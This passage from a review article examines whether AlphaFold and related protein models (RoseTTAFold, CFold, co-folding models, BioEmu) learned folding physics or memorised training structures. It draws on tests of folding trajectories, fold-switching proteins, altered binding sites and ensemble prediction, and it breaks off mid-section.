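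AlphaFold 2 was harder to include because it does most of its computation on tables of numbers that don't specify a 3D shape. DeepMind had trained extra copies of the structure module to turn these tables into coordinates after each Evoformer block, and it gave Outeiral and colleagues the resulting trajectories, one per protein.

To classify a trajectory, they tracked the native contacts between each pair of helices or strands and noted when these formed fastest. They called the trajectory two-state if all the pairs came together at about the same time, and multistate if the pairs formed in separate groups. They then used AUROC to measure how well each program's trajectories distinguished two-state proteins from multistate ones. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen two-state protein has a larger share of two-state trajectories than a randomly chosen multistate protein, so guessing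 gives 0.5.

The best program was RoseTTAFold, a network from David Baker's laboratory with a design similar to AlphaFold 2's. Its AUROC was 0.675, while chain length alone scored 0.739. All seven programs did significantly better than guessing, but none did better than chain length. AlphaFold had only one trajectory per protein, so a comparable AUROC could not be calculated for it. It classified 61% of the proteins correctly, averaged over the two classes, the same as RoseTTAFold. A simple rule fitted to chain length got 66%.

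Outeiral and colleagues found no clear link between how accurately a program predicted structures and how well it classified folding. In the 200-trajectory test, EVfold predicted structures least accurately but came second to RoseTTAFold at classifying folding. If better structure prediction came from a better model of folding, EVfold should have ranked near the bottom. With 10 trajectories per protein, the programs with worse structures did tend to classify folding worse, but the researchers thought the small number of runs might explain this.

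Folding rates gave a similar result. For 79 two-state proteins, Outeiral and colleagues compared each protein's measured folding rate with the point in the trajectory at which it folded. Faster-folding proteins should fold earlier, giving a negative correlation. AlphaFold's correlation was negative but weak, at −0.23, and the researchers did not claim it was statistically significant. The correlations for EVfold and Rosetta had the wrong sign. Chain length again predicted folding rate better than any of the programs. It also did better than contact order, contrary to the 1998 study by Plaxco, Simons and Baker, which had about a sixth as many proteins.

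The predicted intermediates matched experiments worst of all. Experimenters can tell which parts of an intermediate have folded by putting the protein in heavy water, where exposed hydrogen atoms swap with deuterium and buried ones mostly do not. Such data existed for the intermediates of 11 proteins. EVfold was the only program that identified the contacts in these intermediates better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.530, and RoseTTAFold was significantly worse than chance at 0.441. Repeated runs of the same program usually produced different intermediates for the same protein. AlphaFold did poorly on seven of the nine proteins for which the researchers report its results, and the other two were the smallest. Between 30 and 40% of its intermediate structures also had too many overlapping atoms to be physically realistic.

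### What the trajectories can and cannot show

This is good evidence against treating AlphaFold's intermediate shapes as a record of folding. It is weaker evidence that the network learned nothing about folding, because there was little reason to expect its layers to follow the order in which a protein folds. The alignment provides evidence about contacts along the whole chain before the first layer runs, so AlphaFold can place distant residues together at a stage when a real chain would still be loose. Its structure module also moves residues independently and lets them pass through one another. Mehta (2026), in *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, notes that the network has no time axis and that recycling only refines a prediction. Even so, weakening the network's weights made contacts in the protein ubiquitin break in roughly the order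 that experiments show.

The comparison with chain length shows only which of the two is the better predictor on its own. A trajectory could be a worse predictor than length and still add information to it. Using only one AlphaFold trajectory per protein also made a weak signal even harder to detect. Some of the experimental labels are uncertain too. Outeiral and colleagues moved ubiquitin from the multistate group to the two-state group because the database entry was for a mutant, and they point out that a protein's folding behaviour can change with temperature and acidity.

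### Pathways in runs without an alignment

Chang and Perez thought AlphaFold might show more of what it had learned about folding if it had to find the structure without help. They looked closely at the runs for proteins G and L, a mutant of each, ubiquitin, and a small SH3 domain. Proteins G and L are a useful pair because they have the same fold but reach it by different routes.

In these runs, AlphaFold first predicted the hairpin (two neighbouring strands joined by a tight turn) at the end of protein G. The hairpin at the start of the chain then appeared with its strands slightly out of line, and later shifted into place. Experiments and simulations had found the same order and the same misalignment. For protein L, AlphaFold predicted the first hairpin before the last one, as in experiments. The protein G mutant, NuG2, has changes that strengthen the first hairpin, and these reversed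 the order of folding both in the laboratory and in AlphaFold's predictions.

The NuG2 result is the most impressive, because the final fold is the same with or without the mutations and so cannot explain the change in order. But the network could produce this result without containing anything like a folding process. A hairpin with a strongly favourable local sequence tends to form early in a real protein, and it is also the easiest part to predict from sequence alone. The runs could follow the real order simply because both depend on local preferences. Chang and Perez describe the general pattern as "local first, global later", which fits this explanation.

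Chang and Perez got a similar result with a much larger protein, fibronectin, using a 368-residue piece with four domains in a row. AlphaFold predicted the first domain in one round and the third domain last. The third is also the least stable in the laboratory, at 1.2 kcal/mol compared with 6.1 for the fourth. Nobody has described in detail how the whole piece folds, so this is evidence about relative stability more than about a pathway.

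The matches are also qualitative, and the runs depend on their settings. Ubiquitin reached its native structure with two, three or four recycles per round, while more recycling could trap it in a wrong shape. Chang and Perez found no setting that worked best in general, and they illustrate the runs that reached the native structure with the fewest recycles. Helices appeared too early, often before anything could hold them in place. For the designed sequences, AlphaFold usually went straight to the final structure, even where Chang and Perez thought it should have shown intermediates. They suggest using the method to generate hypotheses for experimenters to test, which seems about right.

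### Tests against solved intermediates

A more direct test would compare predicted folding intermediates with experimental structures of those intermediates, but very few such structures exist. Wells, Newaz and colleagues searched the literature for them in *Unavailability of experimental 3D structural data on protein folding dynamics* (2025) and found structures for only six proteins. Two of the studies concerned complete chains, and the other four concerned chains that were still being synthesized. A cell builds a chain one residue at a time, so the early part can start to fold before the rest exists.

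Wells and colleagues gave AlphaFold 2 the partial sequences of those four proteins. Its predictions for the finished proteins had TM-scores of 0.80 to 0.96. Its predictions for the unfinished chains scored between 0.14 and 0.47 against nine of the 11 experimental structures, which means the wrong fold, and just above 0.5 against the other two. On a subset of the data, they also tried using the finished native structure, cut off at the point the chain had reached, as the prediction. This crude method did about as well as AlphaFold, with each better in half of the cases.

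The test put AlphaFold at a disadvantage in some ways. AlphaFold received no information about the ribosome, the machine that builds the chain and confines part of it in a narrow tunnel. Some intermediates had three experimental structures that did not share a fold, so one prediction could not match them all. Wells and colleagues did not use Chang and Perez's procedure, so their result doesn't refute it, but it does show that AlphaFold's accuracy on native structures does not carry over to partly built chains.

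The shortage of data also affects programs designed to predict pathways. Wells and colleagues describe one, Pathfinder, whose developers tested it on 30 proteins. They judged 11 of the predicted pathways good and six poor, and could not properly check the other 13.

### A model trained to have an energy

In 2026 Roney and other researchers released ProteinEBM, a network that outputs an energy explicitly. Gharaie Amirabadi (2026), in *ProteinEBM Online*, a tutorial from a company that offers the model as a service, summarises their results. The model assigns an energy E to each shape x of a sequence s, such that

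probability of shape x ∝ e^(−E(x, s))

In physics, the same formula holds with the energy divided by kT, the typical thermal energy. ProteinEBM's probabilities come from its training data, which are mostly experimental and predicted structures, so its energies correspond to no particular temperature and have no physical units.

ProteinEBM ranks Rosetta's decoys with an average correlation of 0.838, compared with 0.757 for Rosetta's own energy and 0.925 for AlphaFold in a similar test. Because ProteinEBM has an explicit energy, researchers can also start from an unfolded chain and let it move toward lower energy with some random motion. Of 800 such runs for NuG2, 20 came within 3 ångströms of the native structure. Some other proteins never reached their native structures, even though the model would have scored those structures well. In other cases, the model wrongly gave low energies to shapes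 with two strands swapped.

Gharaie Amirabadi's runs show how far these energies are from physical ones. The same NuG2 structure scored 1,524 in one job and 1,573 in another, because the program rotates each structure at random before scoring it and the network's output depends on the rotation. A real molecule's energy does not change when it rotates in empty space. The 49-unit difference is also large compared with the 77-unit effect of the one mutation in the tutorial. The steps of a run also do not correspond to any physical length of time. *Can We Extract Physics-like Energies from Generative Protein Diffusion Models?*, a 2025 preprint, treats the relation between such learned functions and thermodynamics as a fundamental question for the field.

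AlphaFold has probably learned an energy function in Roney and Ovchinnikov's loose sense, and biologists have good reason to use its confidence scores to choose between candidate structures. For most natural proteins, it needs an alignment or a template to find the right region to search. The evidence that it has learned a folding pathway comes mainly from a few small, well-studied proteins, and knowledge of local sequence preferences could explain most of the matches to their known pathways.

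## Proteins with two folds and altered binding sites

AlphaFold can pick a native structure out of a set of decoys, but Roney and Ovchinnikov's test of this ability counted only one structure per protein as correct, and some proteins have two native structures. AlphaFold should score both well if it has learned something close to an energy function, but it may find only one if it has mainly learned which fold goes with which family of sequences. In a similar test for binding, researchers change a protein until a molecule that normally binds to it should no longer bind, then check whether the prediction changes.

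### One sequence, two folds

KaiB is a protein of about 108 residues that helps run the daily clock of cyanobacteria. *Predicting multiple conformations via sequence clustering and AlphaFold2* (Wayment-Steele, Ojoawo and colleagues, 2023) describes its two folds. By day KaiB is mostly in its ground state, with helices (α) and strands (β) in the order βαββααβ, which no other protein in the Protein Data Bank shares. At night about 40 residues near the end of the chain rearrange, the order becomes βαβαββα, and KaiB binds to KaiC. This fold-switched state resembles a common fold called thioredoxin. In the best-studied KaiB the ground state is more stable, yet AlphaFold 2 predicts the fold-switched state from the full alignment.

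RfaH, a bacterial protein that helps control certain genes, changes more drastically. The last part of its chain forms a bundle of helices packed against the rest of the protein. When RfaH binds RNA polymerase (the enzyme that copies genes into RNA) and a particular stretch of DNA, this part comes loose and refolds into a β-sheet. Wayment-Steele and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.5–4% of all proteins switch folds.

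Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, tested AlphaFold on 92 fold-switching proteins. The databank held both structures of each protein when DeepMind trained the version of AlphaFold 2 used in the study, so its training data probably included both. The team also tried AlphaFold 3, and they supplied binding partners where they could, because binding often triggers the switch. They also ran two methods that alter the alignment to make AlphaFold 2 produce more varied shapes. SPEACH_AF overwrites chosen columns with alanine, and AF-Cluster splits the alignment into groups of similar sequences and makes predictions from each group. In all, the team generated more than 280,000 predicted structures and scored only the region that changes fold.

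| Method | Proteins with both folds found, out of 92 |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, standard version | 11 |
| AlphaFold 2, version for complexes | 12 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 7 |
| SPEACH_AF | 7 |
| AF-Cluster | 18 |
| All methods combined | 32 |

A lack of evolutionary evidence explains only some of the failures. An earlier analysis found coevolution specific to each of the two folds in 56 of these proteins, but AlphaFold 2 still missed a fold in 35 of them.

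The confidence scores made things worse. Of all the AF-Cluster models, 30% matched neither known fold, but among the highest-ranked models the share was nearly 70%. Chakravarty and colleagues also used Roney and Ovchinnikov's ranking method to choose the lower-energy member of each pair of real structures. It was right half the time, as guessing would be. This is a serious limit on the learned-energy hypothesis, although the task is hard because the energy differences can be small. In one KaiB, for example, Wayment-Steele and colleagues measured 89% of the molecules in the ground state and 11% in the other. At room temperature that corresponds to

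ΔG = RT × ln(89/11) ≈ 0.59 × 2.1 ≈ 1.2 kcal/mol

A network that recognises well-formed proteins could reject poor decoys and still have no basis for choosing between two well-formed folds.

Chakravarty and colleagues then generated about 280,000 more models for seven proteins outside the training data, and AlphaFold succeeded on one. Five were distant relatives of RfaH, and the success was the one whose switching region most resembled that of the RfaH in the databank. The sixth, Sa1, is an engineered protein that changes fold with temperature, and AlphaFold never predicted its helical form. The seventh, BCCIPα, is a human protein whose sequence is 80% identical to that of BCCIPβ but whose structure is completely different. More than half of the BCCIPα models had BCCIPβ's structure.

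The score of one in seven is only a rough guide. AF-Cluster produced helical forms for four of the RfaH relatives, but with very low confidence, and it did the same for two relatives that don't switch. BCCIPα may not switch folds, and its only known structure comes from a complex with another protein. Chakravarty and colleagues mention that a newer sampling method, AFsample2, found Sa1's helical fold.

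### Evidence for memorisation

Chakravarty and colleagues argue that AlphaFold 2 predicted some second folds because its weights had stored those structures during training. Their main example is RfaH. On the first pass, before any recycling, the last part of RfaH was predicted as a β-sheet. Over the next two passes it became helical. AlphaFold draws a fresh sample of sequences from the alignment for each pass, so the team tested whether the new samples had caused the change. Each sample gave a β-sheet when run alone for a single pass, so the helices did not seem to come from the alignment.

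They next gave the network the sequence of this last part without any related sequences. All 25 models were helical bundles, although in the laboratory this part folds into a sheet when separated from the rest of the protein. AlphaFold 2 correctly predicted the two-chain form of the immune protein XCL1 from a single sequence in a single pass, whereas AlphaFold 3 was wrong by more than 16 ångströms.

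A more direct test is to train the same kind of network without the second folds. In *Structure prediction of alternative protein conformations*, Bryant and Noé (2024) had already built such a network, CFold, using AlphaFold 2's design but keeping only one conformation of each protein in the training data. Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, ran CFold on eight fold-switching proteins. AlphaFold 2 had predicted both folds for seven of the eight, but CFold's training data contained both folds for only one.

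CFold predicted every fold that had been in its training set and no others when given full alignments. Schafer and Porter then thinned the alignments in several ways, generating a total of 1,300 to 4,300 models per protein. Only one method recovered a fold outside the training set with high confidence, and only for one KaiB. That success depended on a lenient TM-score threshold of 0.6. There were no successes at 0.8, the threshold Bryant and Noé had used.

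CFold was trained on just over 50,000 structures and AlphaFold 2 on more than 100,000, so AlphaFold 2 might have learned more general rules instead of memorising more folds. Schafer and Porter think this is unlikely, because other researchers found that the same design performs nearly as well with 10,000 structures. But general accuracy could level off well before the ability to predict rare second folds does. Schafer and Porter acknowledge that the best test would be to retrain AlphaFold 2 on everything except these second folds, which would be very expensive.

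A later result weakens one of the original arguments for memorisation. Lee and Porter (2026), in *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, report that CFold also predicts a helical bundle from the last part of RfaH alone. CFold was not trained on the helical form of RfaH, so AlphaFold 2 need not have memorised that form to make the same prediction. The sequence may favour helices locally, or resemble the sequences of helical bundles in other proteins. The results for the whole protein are better evidence of memorisation, because AlphaFold 2 confidently predicts the helices from the full alignment, while CFold predicts the sheet.

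Reliance on known structures can also produce confident mistakes. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* (Chakravarty, Lee and Porter, 2024) gives the example of pro-interleukin-18, the precursor of a human immune signal. AlphaFold 2 and 3 both predict that it has the structure of the finished protein, which was probably in their training data. Experiments showed that the precursor has a different structure.

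### AF-Cluster and its critics

Wayment-Steele and colleagues, who developed AF-Cluster, explain its successes differently. They think an alignment can contain coevolutionary signals for both folds, with one signal masking the other. When they gave AlphaFold 2 only the 50 closest relatives of a KaiB, it predicted the ground state. With the closest 100, it went back to predicting the fold-switched state. Splitting the alignment into 329 clusters produced high-confidence models of both. When they ran the clusters through MSA Transformer, a network trained only on sequences, it also found contacts belonging to each fold.

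They tested two predictions in the laboratory. AF-Cluster predicted the fold-switched state for a little-studied KaiB whose close relatives favour the ground state, and nuclear magnetic resonance gave a structure within 1.9 ångströms of the model. For the second prediction, they compared the clusters that predicted each fold and chose three substitutions that should reverse the balance in the KaiB with the 89:11 ratio. The substitutions raised the share of molecules in the fold-switched state from 11% to 86%, a shift of about 2.3 kcal/mol.

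These results are impressive because nobody knew the answers beforehand. But the databank already contained both of KaiB's folds, so the results don't show that AlphaFold can predict a fold missing from its training data. In Wayment-Steele and colleagues' KaiB runs, the less stable fold had the higher pLDDT, so a higher confidence score did not mean a more stable fold.

Schafer, Chakravarty and colleagues (2024), in *Sequence clustering confounds AlphaFold2*, a critique that *Nature* later published, raise three main objections:

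- Clustering may be unnecessary. For RfaH, 5 of 21 models from randomly chosen sequences had an accurate switching region, compared with 10 of 250 from clusters. (Twenty-one models is a small sample, and for KaiB, Wayment-Steele and colleagues had found random samples much worse than clusters.)
- AF-Cluster predicts second folds for proteins that lack them. It gave a ground state to two KaiBs that experimenters have seen only in the fold-switched form. The critics' own method, CF-random, which draws small random samples of sequences, made one of the same two mistakes.
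- JPred4, an older program that predicts only where helices and strands lie, reproduced all the KaiB predictions that Wayment-Steele and colleagues had confirmed, including the triple mutant. Local sequence preferences might therefore be enough to explain them.

The two groups also disagree about what happens without an alignment. Wayment-Steele and colleagues report that AlphaFold 2 gets the little-studied KaiB wrong from its sequence alone, while the critics report that all the KaiB predictions can be reproduced from single sequences.

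According to Lee and Porter, Wayment-Steele and colleagues replied with 12 of the 345 clusters for RfaH and another fold-switching protein, Mad2. From each of the 12, AlphaFold 2 predicted a known fold at least half the time. It did so less often when they shuffled each column to break up the pair patterns, so they concluded that coevolution in the clusters matters. Lee and Porter respond that this doesn't address the main question, which is whether AlphaFold needs to have been trained on the second fold. They used CFold to predict 1,200 structures from the same 12 clusters, and none matched experiment.

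Both findings could be correct. The pair patterns in a small cluster may be strong enough to make AlphaFold 2 produce a fold it has already learned, but too weak to specify a new one. The critics have the better evidence on whether AlphaFold can find unseen folds. Porter co-wrote their review as well as the critique, the 92-protein benchmark and the CFold test, so the review isn't a neutral summary. Other researchers still find useful signals in alignments. *Leveraging Sequence Purification for Accurate Prediction of Multiple Conformational States with AlphaFold2* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports confident predictions of alternative shapes from carefully selected sequences. *Exploration of the structural and functional diversity in the metamorphic RfaH subfamily* surveys RfaH's relatives and reports that AlphaFold 2's predictions of similar folds fall into distinct branches of the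 family tree.

Physical simulation hasn't solved the problem either. Lee and Porter note that fold switching usually takes seconds or longer, and that researchers have simulated the transition between two known folds but have never used simulation to discover an unknown second fold.

### Binding sites that should no longer bind

AlphaFold 3 and other co-folding models predict the structure of a protein together with its ligand, a small molecule that binds to it. On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 places about 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms of their experimental position, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested whether this accuracy reflects the forces that hold a ligand in place.

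They began with CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell. ATP is negatively charged, and several positively charged residues help to hold it. Masters and colleagues picked the 11 residues whose side chains come within 3.5 ångströms of it and replaced all of them at once, in three ways:

- Removal: every residue becomes glycine, whose side chain is a single hydrogen atom.
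- Packing: every residue becomes phenylalanine, whose bulky, oily side chain fills the pocket.
- Inversion: every residue becomes one with very different properties. For example, small alanine becomes large tryptophan.

For the inversions they used a standard measure of how much two amino acids differ:

difference = √[ (Δp/σ_p)² + (Δv/σ_v)² ]

Here Δp and Δv are the differences in polarity and volume between the two amino acids, and σ_p and σ_v are the standard deviations of those differences. Swapping alanine for tryptophan gives 4.23.

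They also altered ligands. They added methyl groups one at a time to glucose, which binds to a different enzyme, so that it lost hydrogen bonds and became bulkier. In ATP, they replaced the negatively charged phosphates with neutral or positively charged groups. They tested four co-folding models: AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. To check their expectations, they simulated the altered systems with a force field and estimated the probability that the ligand was bound.

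| System | Probability bound in simulation | What the co-folding models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| CDK2 with ATP, unaltered | 0.61 | All four put ATP in the right place |
| Removal | 0.42 | All four kept it there |
| Packing | 0.00 | RoseTTAFold and Chai-1 kept it fully in the pocket; where it moved, it still favoured the pocket |
| Inversion | 0.00 | ATP stayed in the original site, often overlapping other atoms |
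| Glucose with one methyl | 0.81 | Chai-1 moved it out; the others barely changed |
| Glucose with three or more methyls | 0.00 | AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold gradually moved it out; Boltz-1 kept it close to the site |
| ATP with three positive charges | 0.00 | AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved it partly out; the others hardly moved it |

The simulations show that some of these tests are fairer than others. With the side chains removed, ATP can still bind to backbone atoms and nothing blocks it, so leaving it in the pocket is not clearly a mistake. Masters and colleagues praise Chai-1 for responding to the first methyl group on glucose, but in the simulation that ligand stays bound about four-fifths of the time, so Chai-1 probably responded too soon. The packing and inversion results are much stronger evidence against the models. A co-folding model has to put the ligand somewhere, but it could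 put it elsewhere on the protein's surface.

Because CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, Masters and colleagues repeated the three binding-site tests on MEK1 with an inhibitor, a complex that was in none of the models' training data. Three of the models put the inhibitor in nearly the same position every time, and RoseTTAFold was wrong even without alterations. The team then ran AlphaFold 3 on a standard set of 285 complexes. Of those it had originally predicted correctly, more than half kept the same ligand position after each kind of alteration. Even among complexes with a confidence score above 80, between 42% and 52% still had the ligand in its original position after the alterations, compared with 78% before.

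One likely cause is that a search for relatives of the altered protein returns much the same sequences and templates as before, so most of the network's input still describes a working binding site.

### New ligands and new receptors

Deliberately disrupted binding sites are unusual, so a chemist might care more about how the models handle ordinary new molecules. Kim, Correy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes*. Their test set was unusually good because they had determined the structures of 557 ligands bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, and had not yet made them public.

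AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 ångströms of their actual positions, and Boltz-2 placed 52%. DOCK3.7, a conventional program that scores positions with simple physics, placed 41%, although it was limited to one fixed protein structure. AlphaFold 3's accuracy did not depend noticeably on how closely a ligand resembled the Mac1 ligands released before its training, so it was doing more than reproducing the position of a near-identical molecule.

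However, all 557 ligands bind in the same active site, and as many as 326 earlier Mac1 ligands from the same research programme were public before the models' training cut-offs. The test shows that co-folding models can fit new molecules into a familiar pocket. They did much worse when the pocket changed shape. In 20 of the complexes, a loop of the protein moves by about 8 ångströms, and AlphaFold 3 missed every one of these movements. It correctly predicted 4 of 19 backbone flips at another point in the protein, and predicted 8 flips that did not occur. Kim and colleagues caution that contacts within the crystals may have helped cause some of these movements.

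*On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* (Zhang, Friesner and colleagues, 2026) tested Boltz-1x, a version of Boltz-1, on less familiar pockets. GPCRs are receptors in the cell membrane and the targets of many drugs. The test used 253 structures of human GPCRs with ligands, all from receptor families absent from the model's training data. Boltz-1x predicted the bundle of seven helices that GPCRs share well, with an average error of 1.44 ångströms, but its top-ranked ligand position was within 2.5 ångströms of the true one in only 37% of cases. It often put ligands that bind elsewhere on the receptor into the main pocket, where most known ligands bind.

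Its confidence scores were more useful here than for fold-switching proteins. When confidence in the fit between receptor and ligand was above 0.95 (out of 1), more than three-quarters of the positions were right, and all the cases of a ligand forced into the main pocket scored below 0.80. Similarity to the training data was a poor guide to accuracy, as it had been for Mac1.

### Which failures more data might cure

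In the Protein Data Bank, related sequences nearly always share a fold, and related proteins usually bind similar molecules in the same place. A network that has learned these regularities will be right most of the time and will have a high average score on a benchmark drawn from the same databank. A benchmark that lists only one structure per protein cannot detect a missing second fold. The fold-switching and binding-site tests used cases where the regularities do not hold, and accuracy fell sharply.

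More structures of the usual kind would fix particular cases. AlphaFold 2 predicts second folds that CFold misses, probably because they were in its training data. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the training data contain too few ligands that bind outside the main pocket, which new structures could correct. But the benefit may not extend to complexes outside the training data. The newer Boltz-2 had been trained on 73 of Zhang and colleagues' 253 complexes, and most of its improvement over Boltz-1x was on those. The two models did not differ significantly on the other 180.

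Correcting other failures would require a different kind of data. To learn which of two folds is more stable, a network would need measurements of how much of each is present at a given temperature. Lee and Porter point to new methods that measure the stability of many proteins at once. The databank records complexes that formed but very few cases where molecules failed to bind. Measurements of mutations that abolish binding could supply the missing examples. Adding ordinary complexes to the training data probably would not help, since Masters and colleagues found no link between the number of training examples and how well AlphaFold 3 responded to altered binding sites.

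Evolutionary data alone can't distinguish a correct structure from an incorrect one with almost the same contacts. Schafer and Porter found such a case in GB98-T25I, an engineered protein with two folds. CFold gave an incorrect structure a confidence of 0.82 and the correct helical one 0.70, although their contact maps were nearly identical. Schafer and Porter suggest building physical knowledge into the network, and Masters and colleagues recommend the same to prevent overlapping atoms. Physics can also help after the prediction. Zhang and colleagues took 84 complexes in which Boltz-1x had found roughly the right pocket but the wrong ligand position. Physics-based docking recovered a good position among its top five for 45 of them, but usually failed when the predicted receptor left no room for the ligand. Most of that team works for Schrödinger, which sells the docking software.

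## Models of protein motion trained on physics simulations

AlphaFold 2 learned from finished structures and related sequences. Newer networks called ensemble predictors also learn from simulations of moving proteins and sometimes from measurements of stability. *AI-based Methods for Simulating, Sampling, and Predicting Protein Ensembles* (2025), a review, describes Microsoft Research's BioEmu as the largest effort of this kind. *Scalable emulation of protein equilibrium ensembles with generative deep learning* (2025), by BioEmu's developers Lewis, Hempel and colleagues, reports that the model's free energies are typically within about 1 kcal/mol of those from simulations and experiments. Free energies bear on protein stability, a question researchers had mostly left to physical theory.

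### What BioEmu predicts

The molecules of a protein in solution don't all have the same shape at any moment. Loops swing, domains open and close, and occasionally a whole chain unfolds. At equilibrium, each molecule keeps changing shape, but the share of molecules in each state stays constant, with larger shares in states of lower free energy. A set of shapes in these proportions is called an equilibrium ensemble.

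AlphaFold usually predicts one state, whereas BioEmu samples the whole ensemble. For the KaiB with 89% of its molecules in one fold and 11% in the other, a perfect sample of 1,000 structures would contain about 890 of the first fold and 110 of the second. A user could then see both structures and calculate the energy difference between them.

BioEmu first runs AlphaFold 2's Evoformer on the sequence and its alignment. A diffusion model then uses the resulting tables to generate each structure in as few as 30 to 50 denoising steps. Each structure comes from a new random start, so it is independent of the others. In molecular dynamics, by contrast, each shape differs only slightly from the one before, so a simulation can stay in one state for a long time before it reaches another. BioEmu produces 10,000 structures in minutes to a few hours on one graphics processor. It predicts only the backbone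 and the first carbon of each side chain, and other programs add the rest.

### Three kinds of training data

Lewis and colleagues trained the network in three stages:

1. Structures. They began with a clustered version of the AlphaFold database and processed it so that the network would learn to associate each sequence with a variety of structures.
2. Simulations. They added more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics, covering thousands of proteins. This is about 25 times as much as in the Anton study of 12 fast-folding proteins. Simulations are often too short to show states in their proper proportions, so where possible the team corrected the proportions. For this they used experimental data or Markov state models, the method that Nagel and colleagues applied to HP35.
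3. Stabilities. They used laboratory measurements for 502,442 variants of 361 proteins. These measurements came without structures, so at each training step the network generated some quickly, in eight denoising steps. The program then compared the folded fraction with the measured one and adjusted the weights to reduce the difference.

Training on simulations corrected at least one mistake from the first stage. The network had produced two shapes for part of the membrane protein CD9, both known from crystals, but after this training it produced only one. Lewis and colleagues consider this correct because a single folded copy of the protein cannot take on the other shape.

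### From a count to a free energy

Olsson, Noé and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Under the Streetlight*, explain how to turn an ensemble into a stability. Count a structure as folded if it has more than half of the native contacts, and let p be the folded fraction. Then

stability = RT × ln[p / (1 − p)]

If 9,900 of 10,000 structures are folded, p is 0.99 and the stability at 300 K is

0.596 × ln(0.99 / 0.01) = 0.596 × ln(99) ≈ 2.7 kcal/mol

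| Folded share of the sample | Stability (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 1.3 |
| 99% | 2.7 |
| 99.9% | 4.1 |
| 99.99% | 5.5 |

An error of 1 kcal/mol would change the 99% in the example to about 95% or 99.8%. This may not matter for a protein that is nearly always folded. For KaiB, the same error could change the 89:11 split to 60:40 or 98:2.

Counting also fails for very stable proteins. At 8 kcal/mol, only about one molecule in 670,000 is unfolded, so a sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. For proteins more stable than this, Lewis and colleagues could check only whether BioEmu's samples were always folded, which they were.

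### Accuracy and speed

Lewis and colleagues also used the Anton simulations to test the network after its first stage of training. They trained it further on 11 of the 12 fast-folding proteins and predicted the ensemble of the twelfth, then repeated this for each protein. Before this extra training, the network predicted native structures but did poorly on the rest of the ensemble. Afterwards, its average error in free energy was 0.74 kcal/mol, ranging from 0.30 to 1.63. Two force fields can differ by as much. The network also predicted some of the partly folded shapes seen in the simulations, such as protein G with half of its sheet formed. These results are impressive for a network given only 11 extra examples, although all 12 proteins are small and fold unusually quickly.

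The full model had an average error of 0.9 kcal/mol on 17 protein domains with long simulations. Against laboratory measurements, its average error was just under 0.9 kcal/mol for stability and under 0.8 for the effect of a mutation, with rank correlations of about 0.6. These errors are large compared with many real effects, such as those of the norleucine substitutions in HP35, each of which changed the protein's stability by only about 0.5 kcal/mol.

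Lewis and colleagues also checked whether BioEmu could find known alternative shapes:

| Type of change | Known structures found |
|---|---|
| Large movements of whole domains | 83% |
| Local unfolding | 70% of folded forms, 81% of unfolded forms |
| Binding pockets hidden in the unbound protein | 86% of bound forms, 56% of unbound forms |

A structure counted as found if at least 0.1% of the samples came close to it. The test therefore shows that BioEmu can produce these shapes, but not that it produces them in the right proportions.

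For the fast-folding proteins, BioEmu needed between less than a minute and about an hour of processor time. The simulations would have taken from 2,000 to more than 100,000 hours on the same kind of processor, so BioEmu was 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. Olsson and colleagues argue that comparisons like this flatter new methods. Chemists who want a free energy rarely run a plain simulation, because they have faster techniques that push a protein out of states it has already visited. Olsson and colleagues also want developers to report the cost of producing the training data. (Frank Noé, who led the BioEmu project, co-wrote this critique.)

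### Independent tests

Other groups have found BioEmu better at predicting which shapes a protein can take than how common each one is. *Assessing the Performance of BioEmu in Understanding Protein Dynamics* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared BioEmu with simulations of 50 proteins. The model reproduced the pattern of flexible and rigid regions well for 39 of them, and the average distances between residues for 43.

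They then tested ten proteins that change shape when they bind a ligand. Without the ligand, the unbound shape should be more common. BioEmu produced both shapes for nine of the ten, but its samples favoured the bound shape in every case. Related structures in the Protein Data Bank and the AlphaFold database showed a similar bias, so Zha and colleagues suspect that BioEmu's bias comes from the first stage of training and that the later stages were too weak to remove it. Lewis and colleagues had suggested a similar cause for the poor results on unbound pockets.

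In three proteins, BioEmu also failed to distinguish mutations that drive cancer from harmless ones. Some harmless mutations changed the predicted ensemble more than the harmful ones did. This is weaker evidence, because a mutation can cause cancer without much changing how often the protein takes each shape.

Quinn and Bent (2026), in *Ablating Design Choices for Protein Ensemble Generators Across Structural Regimes*, compared ensembles with laboratory data instead of simulations. X-ray scattering measures a protein's overall size and shape, while chemical shifts from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) depend on the local shape of the backbone. In their results, an error near 1 means agreement within the uncertainty of the method:

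| Model | Scattering, ordered proteins | Scattering, disordered | NMR, ordered | NMR, disordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioEmu | 2.06 | 3.50 | 1.04 | 1.48 |
| IDPFold2, designed for disordered proteins | 2.51 | 2.43 | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| Quinn and Bent's own small model | 2.42 | 2.01 | 1.24 | 1.40 |

BioEmu did well on ordered proteins but worse than both of the others on disordered ones. One likely reason is that its longer disordered chains are too spread out. According to polymer theory, the radius of a disordered chain should grow roughly as its length to the power 0.5 to 0.59, but in BioEmu's ensembles the power was 0.69. Doubling the length would then increase the radius by 61%, compared with at most 51% in theory.

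Most of Quinn and Bent's changes to their model's architecture made little difference. Changing the source of the disordered training examples mattered more, and they concluded that training data are the main constraint.

Several smaller tests also found problems:

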